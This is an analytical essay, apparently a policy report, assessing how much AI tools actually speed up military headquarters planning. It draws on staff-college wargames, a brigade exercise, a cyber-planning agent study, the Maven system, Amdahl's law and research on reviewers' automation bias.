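The two groups completed nine turns in total in under three hours, plus a shorter one about chemical contamination at a supply base. Other teams at the college, working without AI, completed one or two turns each in the same time. Small Wars Journal reports a fivefold gain but does not make clear whether the two groups played separately. If they did, each completed four or five turns, about two to five times as many as a team without AI. If they shared one game, the gain was four and a half to nine times, but with 32 officers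 taking part.

The article also equates the nine turns with 900 ordinary ones, because the agent ran many random variations within each turn. That overstates the gain, since repeating one move with different luck gives the staff a better idea of the range of outcomes but does not test another decision or enemy response.

Some of the benefits went beyond speed. In the sixth turn, the agent detected that an intermediate base would run short of fuel, which the supply officers had missed. The groups with AI also identified 40 per cent more risks and possible changes of plan than those without, although the article gives no counts. Senior observers judged the AI-assisted groups' final plans comparable to those of an experienced headquarters, but apparently did not grade them blind alongside the other teams' plans.

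The officers had to correct the umpire repeatedly. They raised the enemy's lethality when the umpire underestimated how many missiles would arrive at once, and they stopped supply units from moving without orders. When a conversation grew too long for the model, they had to give it the background again. Each check took 60 to 90 seconds. Even the umpire's shortest reply would take an ordinary reader more than three minutes, so the officers must have divided up the text or skimmed it.

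The three hours also exclude preparation. Instructors had loaded the scenario, doctrine and missile tables, designed a map grid the agent could refer to, and tested the prompts. The instructors trained for this the week before, and the students had two hours of training. Small Wars Journal estimates that another staff would need three to five days to set up the same system. Earlier versions without this groundwork lost track of the scenario or favoured the friendly side too heavily.

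A second trial at the college showed the same bias. According to Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*, the staff first described every friendly action to the agent in detail, and the results consistently favoured friendly forces. For the next course of action, the staff ran two agents side by side, and the one given only the main effort and the key tasks produced more realistic results. The bias may have arisen because the input described friendly actions at greater length than the enemy's. The article's explanation is that too much detail restricted the agent's reasoning. One comparison is not enough to establish either explanation.

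In one turn, a friendly battalion of three companies attacked more than five enemy companies. The agent left the friendly force with 75 per cent of its strength and the enemy with 40 per cent, which the staff thought too optimistic. According to its explanation, the agent had assumed full air and artillery support, while the staff had unconsciously assumed much less. When the staff reran the turn with weak air and artillery support, the friendly force kept 55 per cent of its strength.

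The article concludes that the agent's original reasoning was sound. The reruns support a narrower claim, that the agent's results changed in a sensible direction when its assumptions changed. They cannot confirm that either 75 or 55 per cent is a realistic figure for such an attack. Despite its title, the article reports no times and no comparison with a staff working without AI. The disagreement was useful because it exposed an assumption nobody had stated.

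### A brigade that issued three orders

The college trials covered single steps in a classroom. The 101st Airborne Division brigade that used AI to generate awkward questions about its plan also used it at most other stages of planning. This was during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where visiting units fight a trained opposing force. The officers' account for the Modern War Institute gives times for some of this work.

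When the division's order arrived, an AI tool extracted its tasks, restrictions and deadlines. The brigade sent its battalions a complete warning order within an hour. The brigade then produced three full operations orders during the exercise, each in about 23 hours.

The officers say this pace is well ahead of most brigades, but they give no figure for other brigades or for their own without AI. The exercise had no control group, and the people who ran the experiment also judged it. The officers also say they left two-thirds of the time to the battalions, so the brigade had at least 69 hours between receiving its task and carrying it out. In the river-crossing example, the brigade may keep 16 of its 48 hours, so an order that took 23 hours would have been seven hours late.

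The most useful tool drafted orders from transcribed speech. Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the plans officer used a map to talk through a defensive operation for 20 minutes while colleagues added details. Software transcribed the conversation, and 30 minutes later the AI tool had produced a draft order in the correct format. If that order took the usual 23 hours, the staff finished it about ten hours after the first draft.

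The staff had to spend some of that time checking for errors. During the exercise, they found wrong unit names, boundary lines in the wrong order, invented names for map features, and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The officers say the section chiefs caught these errors before publication, but warn that any one of them could have led troops to fire on their own side or fail to meet on time. The account includes no count of the errors or estimate of how many the chiefs might have missed.

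In the officers' view, the tools saved clerical work, and the commander and planners used that time to understand the problem and decide what risk to accept. The officers do not regard the shorter timeline as the main result. Because the staff put the saved time back into planning, the timeline may understate how much the tools helped. To measure the help, the brigade would have needed someone to record how officers spent their hours with and without the tools, or to grade the finished orders.

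### Plans judged for quality

Two other projects looked mainly at whether AI could contribute to a good plan. Sarjakivi and Moilanen's *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* used Locked Shields 2025, a NATO exercise in which 17 teams defended the computer networks of a fictional country. Each team received the same scenario and order, which made the exercise unusually suitable for comparison.

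The researchers built five agents of increasing complexity and ran each with three language models: OpenAI's GPT-5, an open OpenAI model that can run offline, and an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each combination produced three plans, and the researchers kept the most complete and coherent one. Three experts who had led national teams at the exercise then scored the 15 selected plans.

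The best agent's plan scored seven out of ten. This agent had detailed instructions, a searchable library of documents and relevant facts that the researchers had added by hand. With GPT-5, it also received full marks for its choice of what to defend. All the other agents invented some of the systems to be defended or left some out. The most complex agent tested the best agent's plan with a separate wargaming tool and made it worse, because it concentrated on partly invented technical details and lost the complete list of systems to defend.

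The agents were poor at deciding how many people to use, and on average proposed teams 85 per cent smaller than the real ones. Sarjakivi and Moilanen suggest that the models had learned from older accounts of the exercise, when teams were a tenth of the size or less. The real teams may also have been the wrong size, since the high-performing ones had 23 per cent fewer members than average. Still, such small teams made the agents' plans different from the real ones, and almost all the agents also proposed a flat organisation, whereas most of the real teams had several layers of leaders.

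The comparison with the 17 teams is indirect. The researchers could not obtain the teams' plans, so they reconstructed the main decisions from the reports the teams wrote after the exercise. The experts scored only the agents' plans, so there is no human score to compare with the agents' seven out of ten. A typical human plan might have earned a five or a nine. Choosing the best of three attempts also makes the agents look more reliable than they were, especially since quality varied a lot between attempts.

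Sarjakivi and Moilanen conclude that AI can significantly speed up planning. That is likely, since a language model writes a draft in minutes, but they measured the overall score, whether the plan could be carried out, and the quality of two decisions, not the time taken. The time saved could be small or large for a leader who has to find the invented systems in a plan and correct the size of the team.

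Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory ran a project called Machine Speed Command and Control from 2021 to 2024. It covered planning at the operational level, where a headquarters turns a government's strategic aims into a series of battles and other actions. Turner, Leggatt and colleagues report in *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence* that the team produced 65 ideas for new ways of planning, narrowed them to eight, and built early prototypes of several.

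One prototype, the Stakeholder Mapper, helped planners consider how different groups might react to an event. It searched a small collection of documents, listed the groups with an interest in the event, described what each would want, and showed the source text beside each description. Another prototype helped planners work out which conditions they had to create for a campaign to succeed.

In the tests, two former military planners worked through the Allied invasion of Sicily in 1943 while researchers watched and questioned them. The Stakeholder Mapper took 10 to 15 minutes to answer, so the planners went back to their discussion while they waited. It used Falcon 40B, an open language model now several generations old, and would be much quicker today. A second agent was meant to listen to the planners and suggest questions, but it was not fully working, and researchers imitated parts of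 it by hand.

The tests were meant to guide development before anyone spent much money on it. Two planners are enough to find out whether an idea is useful or confusing. But both belonged to the research team, and no other planners worked on the same problem without the tools, so the tests could not measure a gain in speed. The language model was probably trained on accounts of the invasion of Sicily, so its remarks about how each group would react may draw on what actually happened.

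The project is more useful for its view of what to measure. Turner and colleagues argue that AI should be judged by whether it prompts better thinking and leads to better plans, not by its accuracy, because an operational plan has no correct answer. This is a sensible standard for a complicated campaign, but it is much harder to score than whether an aircraft has enough fuel. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* argues that the effort is still worthwhile, warning that new systems may only produce "bad decisions faster" without tests built around real military problems.

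### Maven and the work of 2,000 people

The American military uses the Maven Smart System for targeting and for keeping a shared picture of the battlefield. Maven puts information from satellites, drones, radars and written reports on one map. Image-recognition software marks objects that may be vehicles, launchers or other items of interest. An operator examines a marked object and can nominate it as a target. The system then tracks the target through checks and approvals, helps staff match it with an available weapon, and passes the details to the unit that will attack it.

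Much of the benefit comes from connecting steps that staffs used to do in separate programs, with people copying coordinates from one to the next. Maven supports planning, but it does not write a division's plan the way the staff college's agents tried to write a briefing.

Supporters of Maven often say that it lets 20 people do the work of 2,000. The claim comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on how the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed and used the system in a series of exercises. The study compares about 20 people in the corps's targeting cell with the more than 2,000 who worked on targeting during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

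The 20 people and the 2,000 did not work on the same problem. The 20 were taking part in an exercise, about 20 years after the 2,000 worked in a real war. Communications, digital maps and guided weapons all improved in between, so the difference cannot all be due to AI. The organisations also differed, since the 2003 operation had to support a full air campaign. The figure of 20 may leave out analysts elsewhere and the engineers who maintain the software and its data.

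The claim is also about staff size, not speed. A cell that needs a hundredth of the staff is not necessarily a hundred times faster, and it may not choose its targets equally well. The comparison suggests that a small team with good software can handle a volume of targets that once needed a very large organisation. A test of how much Maven contributes would give the same targets to two similar cells, only one of which has the system, and record their times and mistakes.

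In *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026), Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser to the army's intelligence staff, makes a similar distinction between finding objects and understanding a situation. He says that automatic target recognition has taken a huge burden off analysts, but that automated analysis in the intelligence community "doesn't exist today". In his view, software can speed up research and searches, but people still have to supply the judgement.

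### Why the gains are smaller than in the Air Force trials

The staff tests used different tasks and measures, so their results allow only a rough comparison.

| Work | Without AI | With AI | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix from a finished sketch (CADET) | 3 to 4 hours, estimated | 22 minutes, including editing | 8 to 11 times |
| Mission analysis at the staff college | About 5 hours | 2 hours, with parts missing | 2.5 times |
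| Wargaming at the staff college | 1 or 2 turns in three hours | 9 turns, from two groups | 2 to 9 times |
| Mission analysis, as advertised by Scale AI | Not published | Not published | 1.4 to 1.6 times |
| A brigade's full order | Not measured | About 23 hours | Unknown |

The 120-fold gain in the Air Force trials was for software alone. The gain for crews using software was perhaps five- to sevenfold, which is only modestly different from the gain in staff work. In CADET's case too, the software took less than two of the 22 minutes.

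The remaining difference probably comes from the work itself. The Air Force problems came with organized data and a clear question, and each answer was a short list of steps. A headquarters staff has to work out what the question is. It reads an order with many annexes, decides which assumptions are safe, agrees on priorities with the commander, and explains the result to people who did not take part. Language models speed up the reading and writing, but people still discuss and decide at human speed.

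The AI tool drafted the brigade's order in 30 minutes, about 2 per cent of the 23 hours that the whole order took. If officers would have needed five hours to write the same draft, the tool saved four and a half hours, and the whole order would have taken 27 and a half hours without it. On that assumption, the tool made drafting ten times as fast but the whole order only 1.2 times as fast. An instant drafting tool would save just another half an hour.

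Preparation also takes up a larger share of the time in staff work. The pair at the college spent half of their two hours setting up the agents, and the wargame needed days of work beforehand. A team that handles 20 similar problems in an hour can spread the preparation time over all of them. A division may write only one plan for a particular river, although it can reuse the doctrine and the instructions for the next plan.

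Finally, staffs tend to spend the time they save. The brigade used it to think about the plan, and the students used it to play more turns. Timing the work then shows little or no gain, even if the plan is better. Nitzl and colleagues' design, which randomly assigned participants and gave everyone the same material, could measure both speed and plan quality if blind judges also graded the plans.

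## Why faster plans may not make a faster headquarters

The third premise in the case for machine speed is that producing plans is what slows a headquarters down. If so, software that writes a plan in a minute should shorten the whole decision cycle. The brigade at Fort Polk casts doubt on this, because its AI tool drafted an order in 30 minutes but the full order still took about 23 hours. A formula from computer engineering can calculate how much speeding up one step shortens the whole cycle, based on the share of the cycle that step takes up.

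### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, an American computer designer, argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a job that they can share. The same reasoning applies to any process made up of steps. If one step takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Here 1 − p is the time that everything else takes, which does not change, and p/s is what remains of the faster step. To double the speed of the whole process, a tool has to speed up steps that take at least half of the time.

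By the American army's rule of thumb, course of action development takes up to 20 per cent of a headquarters' planning time, or nearly five of the division's 24 hours in the river-crossing example. A tool that did this step ten times as fast would make the division's planning 1.22 times as fast. A tool that did it instantly would save less than half an hour more. Planning would then be 1.25 times as fast, and the order would go out after a little over 19 hours.

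The gain is smaller still when measured over the 72 hours from the corps's order to the crossing. An instant tool at the division would make the whole operation only 1.07 times as fast. Brigades and battalions also develop courses of action, and if they had the tool too, the total saving would be about ten hours, making the operation 1.16 times as fast.

The result is very different if "producing plans" means everything a staff does between receiving an order and issuing its own. If all three levels could do that instantly, they would save about 51 of the 72 hours, and the force could cross 3.4 times as soon. Both estimates use the planning time that the rules allot, which may not be the time the work needs. The premise is therefore much stronger for software that does all of a staff's work than for software that generates options, which is what most of the trials tested.

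### One step of thirteen

The Air Force has its own breakdown of the work, which it uses to decide what software to test. According to DefenseScoop, the model divides command and control into 52 subfunctions, each of them a particular choice together with the information needed to make it. Thirteen of the 52 belong to battle management, and generating courses of action is one of the thirteen. Six of them, applied to the disabled ship that needs air cover until a tug arrives, give an idea of the range:

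- Parse orders and plans. The crew works out from its orders that it must keep the ship guarded until the tug gets there.
- Improve situational understanding. It finds out where the tug, its own aircraft and any hostile boats are.
- Perceive an actionable entity. It decides whether a boat heading towards the ship calls for action.
- Match effectors. It ranks the aircraft and other systems that could deal with the boat.
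- Generate battle courses of action. It adds the tanker, the satellite link and whatever else the chosen aircraft needs, and puts everyone's actions in order.
- Facilitate coordination and collaboration. It gets the squadrons, the satellite operators and the cyber team to work to the same plan.

The first, second and sixth come from FedScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management*, which describes how the Air Force drew up the list. Air Force officers worried that companies were building impressive tools on flawed models of battle management, and that these tools could produce bad decisions faster. Brigadier General Jeff Valenzia, who led the work, compared the thirteen functions to black boxes whose interactions nobody understood.

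The software the Air Force wants for generating courses of action depends on the output of another tool. According to the Air Force's invitation to companies, posted on the tender website BidNet Direct, the software starts from a set of systems already matched to the effect the commander wants. It works out which supporting actions the main one needs, then builds a web of events that ends with each participant's position after the action. The matching tool, described in a separate invitation on BidNet Direct, has to produce that set and expose any gaps and conflicts in it. If the matches arrive late, the course-of-action software has to wait for them, however fast it is.

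If all thirteen functions took equally long, an instant course-of-action generator would make battle management 1.08 times as fast, and instant versions of the three functions tested in 2025 would make it 1.3 times as fast. The functions almost certainly take different amounts of time, and generating courses of action could easily be among the slowest, so the true gain may be well above these figures. The Air Force would need to time all thirteen functions to calculate it.

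The thirteen subfunctions also do not cover planning in the usual sense. The Air Force and Navy developed a separate model for that, with 12 subfunctions, according to the Mitchell Institute's *AWS24 Fireside Chat Connecting and Empowering Weapon Systems Transcript* (2024). Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that generating courses of action was "just one small portion of the larger apparatus".

### The time it takes to get one valid plan

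Even within this one step, the time a tool takes to generate a plan overstates its lead. Somebody has to check the plan, and some plans fail. If a share v of plans is valid, a crew needs 1/v attempts on average to get a valid one, so

time per valid plan = (generation time + checking time) / share valid.

Henley reported that in DASH-3 the software took under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were valid. Suppose the software takes one minute per plan and people take 19. Without checking, the software needs 1.03 minutes per valid plan and people need 39.6, a lead of about 38 to 1. If every plan also takes five minutes to check, the times rise to 6.2 and 50 minutes, and the lead falls to about 8 to 1.

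This depends on several assumptions that the published results do not settle. The 19 minutes may have been the time for a batch of three plans, as in DASH-2. People who build a plan themselves do some of the checking as they go. A team with a specialist from each domain would probably have got more than 48 per cent of its plans right. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

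| Assumptions | People, minutes per valid plan | Software, minutes per valid plan | Software's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 39.6 | 1.0 | 38 to 1 |
| Five minutes' checking for every plan | 50.0 | 6.2 | 8 to 1 |
| Five minutes' checking for the software's plans only | 39.6 | 6.2 | 6 to 1 |
| Five minutes' checking, and people also valid 97 per cent of the time | 24.7 | 6.2 | 4 to 1 |
| Five minutes' checking, and people produce three plans in 19 minutes | 23.6 | 6.2 | 4 to 1 |

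The software is still ahead in every row. But once checking takes five minutes, generating plans faster hardly helps, because even an instant generator would only cut the software's time from 6.2 to 5.2 minutes. If each plan took an hour to check, which is not long for a division's order, the software's lead would fall to 2.6 to 1, and most of that lead would come from the difference in validity.

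The formula also assumes that the check catches every bad plan and passes every good one. A constraint checker can come close to that for fuel and distance in seconds. People reviewing the rest of the plan will miss some errors, so a commander who sets aside five minutes may get an invalid plan that has passed the check.

### Reviews and approvals in the air tasking cycle

The most detailed public account of how a headquarters spends its time covers the air tasking order. In *Analyzing the Air Operations Center (AOC) Air Tasking Order (ATO) Process* (2005), three Air Force majors, Conner, Lambertson and Roberson, found that no complete timeline of the process existed, so they built one from Air Force procedures and interviews with instructors. The hours are notional, since nobody timed a real centre. In *Beyond Targeting* (2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and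 Emerging Technology, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compared them with the Air Force's 2024 manual and found the timelines about the same.

| Hours before the order takes effect | Main work |
|---|---|
| 72 to 66 | The commander's guidance becomes a directive for the day |
| 66 to 53 | Air units and the other services nominate targets |
| 53 to 48 | Planners check the nominations, merge them and rank them |
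| 48 to 39 | Lawyers, allies and senior officers review the list, and the air commander or a joint board approves it |
| 39 to 24 | Planners assign aircraft and weapons, and the air commander approves the plan |
| 24 to 12 | The centre adds the details, checks the order and sends it out |
| 12 to 0 | Units prepare their crews and aircraft |

Nine hours pass between the first draft of the target list and its approval. After the two team chiefs review the list, it goes through three meetings. The first is a check against the law of armed conflict and the allies' concerns. In the second, each service confirms that the list meets its commanders' priorities. In the third, senior planners check it a last time. The air commander's briefing comes at least three hours later. If software did everything else in the 72-hour cycle instantly and these nine hours stayed the same, the cycle would be eight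 times as fast. If the units also kept their last 12 hours of preparation, it would be 3.4 times as fast.

Some of this delay has nothing to do with the speed of planning. Conner and colleagues call the three meetings largely redundant, so a commander could save time by merging them, without any AI. The legal check is still required, and a faster planning tool could make it harder if it gives the lawyers more targets to review.

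Conner and colleagues borrow a game from manufacturing to explain why delays accumulate. Players sit in a row, and each rolls a die and passes that many matchsticks to the next player. A player who has only two matchsticks can pass only two, even after rolling a six. Over several turns, the later players fall further below the average roll of 3.5, because good rolls cannot make up for matchsticks that never arrived. If one player got a bigger die, matchsticks would pile up in front of the next. Courses of action would pile up in the same way if a planning tool produced twenty an hour for a commander who can consider only three.

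The thesis also contains evidence for the opposite view. The majors modelled a war with 600 sorties a day, in which the centre works on five orders at once, and found that two teams would need about double their allotted people at the busiest times. One was the production team, which fills in and checks the details of the order. Much of that work is tedious and repetitive, and software that did it could keep the order from going out late, even if the normal cycle stayed at 72 hours. Because a late start is very hard to make up, that would be a real improvement in speed, though it would not show up in a comparison of planning times.

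### What faster planning could save

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could shorten the 72-hour air tasking cycle considerably. They write that it would accelerate steps that take 60 of those hours. But these steps overlap, so they occupy only 48 hours of the cycle. If they became instant, 24 hours would remain and the cycle would be three times as fast.

Their more specific estimates imply a smaller gain. They expect software to assign aircraft to missions in minutes, much as delivery companies assign parcels to vans. With review and correction, they think this step might take a few hours instead of the present 12 to 18. Writing the final order, which now takes six hours, would take only as long as reviewing it. If the new times were three hours and one hour, the cycle would be 14 to 20 hours shorter and 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. They also expect faster targeting but give no hours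 for it, and they doubt that AI can reliably choose weapons and plan the individual missions. These estimates are informed judgements about software that does not yet exist in this form.

The premise looks strongest for late changes. The target list closes 36 hours before the order takes effect, and adding a target after that can mean taking aircraft from another mission, which then needs different aircraft, tankers and escorts. Staffs rarely have time to work through all the consequences by hand. One of the two researchers saw this frustrate General Tommy Franks, the American commander in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. When a couple of dozen targets that planners had already prepared became urgent too late for the next day's order, Franks sometimes had to wait three or four days to hit them. Dynamic targeting could not handle that many because only a few aircraft were on call.

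In such a case the targets have already been prepared, and the aircraft and weapons are mostly in place. Re-planning then accounts for a large share of the delay, so p in Amdahl's formula is high and a fast scheduler could save a day or more. For a completely new operation, p is much lower.

### Data, fuel and ammunition

A scheduler needs current information about its own side, and collecting that can take longer than planning. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco regard access to data as a bigger obstacle than writing the software. In their example, a target requires four cruise missiles of a particular type. The software finds a squadron with two suitable aircraft and two available pilots, but the pilots need a special qualification for that missile, and only the squadron knows whether they have it, so somebody has to call and ask.

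Target lists present a similar problem. Staffs keep them in spreadsheets and slides, and different headquarters often hold different versions. If one headquarters moves a target to the list of places aircraft must not strike, another may keep planning to attack it. A shared database would remove the delay and some of the danger. But units are often reluctant to share their records, because others might misread them or find mistakes. The Pentagon has been trying to solve this for two decades and has made much more progress with intelligence than with records of spare parts, trucks and pilots' qualifications.

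The best tool in DASH-3 avoided the problem because its developers had prepared the data beforehand, but a headquarters would have to prepare its data continuously.

Better targeting software lets artillery fire more often, so guns run out of ammunition sooner. Resupply starts with the firing units reporting what they have left and what they expect to need over the next 72 hours. These reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Staff officers turn them into an order, then arrange trucks, routes and permission to cross other units' areas. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to generate a delivery plan in minutes once the data are available, but they cite no measured delivery times.

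Faster planning can speed up a delivery only so much. Suppose planning an ammunition delivery takes four hours, and loading, driving and unloading take eight. Cutting the planning to ten minutes reduces the total from 12 hours to a little over eight, so the ammunition arrives about one and a half times as fast. There is even less to gain with heavy loads. The brigade that needs another 400,000 gallons of fuel needs 80 tanker loads at 5,000 gallons each, and planning software can't make the tankers drive faster. It could still help by detecting the shortage a day earlier, so that the fuel is already on the road when the commander needs it.

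### When software speeds up several steps

Supporters of machine speed can reply that Amdahl's law limits the speedup from a single tool, but armed forces are buying many. Developers could also write software for the Air Force's other twelve steps, as Breaking Defense points out, and connect it all in one larger system.

The gains would then compound. If a 100-hour cycle has five equal steps, removing one makes the cycle 1.25 times as fast, removing two makes it 1.7 times as fast, and removing four makes it five times as fast. A tool that saves 20 hours speeds up the cycle much more when the cycle has already come down to 40 hours. A modest result from a trial of one tool may therefore understate what that tool would contribute later.

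Software could also let steps run side by side. Lawyers could examine targets as planners add them instead of waiting for a finished list, and brigades could plan from the division's working draft. Armies already do some of this by issuing warning orders early. When steps overlap, the slowest chain of dependent steps sets the total time. Overlap can also waste work, because a brigade that has planned a northern crossing from an early draft has to start again if the division chooses a southern one.

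There is little evidence so far on how much the gains compound. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, reports that after the MASH event, which linked three tools, Ohlund said decision-making had sped up significantly. The main benefit he described was more viable options for commanders. An exercise that followed those options through approval and into action would be a better test.

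Automation is also unlikely to reach every step. The Cipher Brief's *the limits of human oversight at machine speed*, an opinion article, argues that the cycle runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision, even if AI cuts the time for observing and orienting almost to nothing. That is true, but it matters only when the other steps are already short. Ten minutes of thought by a commander adds almost nothing to a 72-hour cycle but may double the length of a ten-minute one. For most headquarters, the more serious human delay is waiting for people to become available, agree with each other and use authority that only they hold.

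Commanders can shorten those waits by delegating authority or approving some actions in advance, but a planning tool can't make these organisational changes by itself. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco similarly write that a faster process rarely improves operations much unless the headquarters also changes who decides, who validates and who oversees the work. They also warn that leaders who see AI speed up some steps may expect the same speed from judgements that still need people and time.

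### Smaller staffs

A headquarters can also use AI to do the same work with fewer people. War on the Rocks argues for smaller, more expert staffs. Its proposal would mainly cut the people who collect information, maintain running estimates and prepare briefings, while keeping experienced officers who can challenge the AI's analysis.

The main benefit of a smaller headquarters would be survival. It needs less equipment, gives off fewer radio signals and can split up or move more easily. American planners are already redesigning command posts for this reason, drawing on Ukraine's experience of hiding from drones and long-range weapons. A smaller headquarters also saves time, because with several fewer vehicles to pack up at each move, it gets back to work sooner.

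Removing half of the people in the plans and future operations cells would shrink a division headquarters by only about 1 per cent, because these cells are such a small part of it. Most of any reduction would have to come from intelligence, logistics and the other sections that contribute to the plan.

It is less certain that a smaller staff would coordinate faster, because the proposal shrinks the sections but keeps an expert from each specialty. If all the specialties have to reconcile their work with each other, cutting their number from twelve to eight would reduce the pairs from 66 to 28, but shrinking the sections would leave the number of pairs unchanged.

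The first drawback of cutting staff is the loss of redundancy. If a section of eight loses its chief and its network connection, the others can probably carry on by telephone and on paper. A section of three may not be able to, especially if it works around the clock with only one person on shift. The two overloaded teams in the air tasking model suggest a similar danger, that a staff large enough on average can still be too small at its busiest hour. If the software fails at that hour, the shortage will be worse than it was before the cuts.

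The second problem is that officers who always plan with software may lose the ability to plan without it, and an opponent has good reason to attack the network or corrupt the data. War on the Rocks notes that decoys and false signals can mislead a headquarters without anyone touching its software. A staff with few analysts left might quickly turn that false picture into plans without noticing the error. Regular exercises with the tools switched off would preserve some of the skill but take up training time.

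A headquarters must also choose how to use the hours the software saves. The brigade at Fort Polk used them to think harder about its plan, and another staff might use them to issue orders sooner. If an army removes the people whose hours were saved, its headquarters becomes harder to find but loses much of both benefits.

War on the Rocks proposes that the Pentagon try the idea in one headquarters first. The trial would be most informative if it compared the smaller staff with a full-sized one that had the same tools, and timed both from the first report of a change until units acted on it. For part of the trial, both staffs should work without the network.

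## Whether people can check plans at the rate machines make them

A headquarters that cuts its staff and buys faster software has fewer people to check more plans. Supporters of machine speed think this is manageable because officers will spend their time questioning plans instead of writing them. Whether they are right depends on how long a proper check takes, how many errors it catches, and whether the reviewers have any evidence beyond the data the software used.

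### Approving, understanding and answering for a plan

An officer can approve a plan in a second but needs longer to understand it, because that requires knowing what the plan assumes and which assumptions would ruin it if they were wrong. An officer who is answerable for the plan has to explain the decision afterwards and bear the consequences.

A person can do one of these without the others. In the example of the disabled ship, a battle manager might approve sending the third aircraft without knowing that a convoy was relying on it. If the convoy then came under attack, he would have to answer for a choice he had not understood.

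Reviewing a recommendation is also a different task from building one, as War on the Rocks points out. Planners find weak points as they reject alternatives, but a reviewer sees only the finished version. Better models may make reviewing harder, because a weak assumption can be harder to notice in a more coherent and persuasive plan.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that commanders develop judgement by exercising it, so officers who routinely defer to software may never acquire the judgement they need to overrule it. They also warn that designers build political choices into software where commanders cannot see them. The weights an optimiser gives to convoys and patrols would be an example. If a contractor sets those weights, the commander answers for someone else's priorities. The argument is theoretical,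 and testing it would take years of following officers' careers.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a headquarters has to check 1,000 decisions in a day, about the number of targets American forces struck in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. At ten minutes each, the checks take 167 person-hours, which requires about 21 people working eight-hour shifts, with seven on duty at any time. At 45 seconds each, the checks take 12.5 person-hours, or one desk staffed for about half the day.

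Twenty-one people are less than 4 per cent of a 580-person division headquarters. A 45-second review is therefore partly a staffing choice, even if the people who make that choice attribute it to the pace of war.

The number of reviewers is only partly a choice, because they need the right skills. If an imagery analyst, a lawyer and a weapons specialist each need ten minutes per decision, the headquarters needs 63 people. Decisions also arrive unevenly. If 500 came within two hours and each needed a single ten-minute review, the headquarters would need 42 reviewers at once or would have to let a queue build up. Extra reviewers do not help when a decision cannot wait ten minutes, such as when a missile is two minutes away. Most planned attacks do not have that problem, because the checks can start days ahead.

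No staff of realistic size could review everything the software generates. At the rate of the second Air Force trial, software would produce 4,500 options an hour, and reviewing each one for ten minutes would take 750 people. In practice, a person looks at the few options the software ranks highest, so the ranking may go unchecked.

The number of flawed plans that pass depends on how many the software produces and how many the reviewers catch:

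flawed plans that pass = number of plans × share flawed × (1 − share of flaws caught).

For 1,000 plans, the results are:

| Share of plans flawed | Reviewers catch 50 per cent | Reviewers catch 90 per cent | Reviewers catch 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 15 | 3 | Fewer than 1 |
| 10 per cent | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| 30 per cent | 150 | 30 | 3 |

The top row matches the failure rate of the best tool in the third Air Force trial, and the bottom row matches that of one company's tool in the second trial. The Air Force has not published a catch rate, so the catch rates in the columns are only illustrative.

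If 3 per cent of 1,000 plans are flawed, and a ten-minute review catches 90 per cent of the flaws while a 45-second review catches half, the longer review stops 12 more flawed plans but takes 154 more hours. That is about 13 hours for each additional flaw caught, which is a lot of time to spend preventing a delayed supply run but little to spend preventing a missile strike on an occupied building.

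A more accurate tool can let more flawed plans through if reviewers relax. If its error rate falls from 10 to 3 per cent but the share of flawed plans that reviewers catch falls from 90 to 50 per cent, the number of flawed plans that pass rises from 10 to 15 per 1,000 plans.

A second reviewer works well only if the two make different mistakes. Two people who each catch 70 per cent of flaws will together catch 91 per cent if their errors are independent. If both consult the same outdated record, the second will probably miss whatever the first missed.

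### Automation bias

Reviewers often accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) distinguish two resulting kinds of error: errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation. They trace both to the user's knowledge and confidence, the design of the system, and the rules and habits of the organisation.

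Their example of the first cause is Tesla's driver-assistance software, which requires the driver to stay alert. American safety investigators examined nearly a thousand crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. Tesla's president had written after a test that he missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Requiring people to pay attention does not ensure that they do, and the same may be true when a planning tool requires an officer's approval.

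*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. The researchers surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to identify aircraft. Some participants got advice from a person and others from an AI system, and the researchers varied how competent the adviser was said to be. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

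People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those with a little more experience tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and people's general trust in AI also affected how much they relied on it. If the pattern holds for officers, a short introductory course could lead sceptical officers to trust the tool too readily.

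The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake. Horowitz and Kahn defend this choice by arguing that the personnel who identify aircraft are fairly junior and have no obvious reason to respond differently. Their argument is less convincing for staff planning because, unlike identifying an aircraft, reviewing a plan may involve many linked assumptions and have no correct answer. The study also did not set out to test time pressure, because earlier research had already linked it to greater automation bias.

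Experiments in medicine suggest that expertise and explanations offer limited protection against bad AI advice. In one, accurate advice modestly improved clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, while biased advice reduced it by about three times as much. When the biased advice came with explanations, accuracy was still about nine percentage points lower than when clinicians worked unaided. Planning tools that explain their recommendations could have the same problem, since an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

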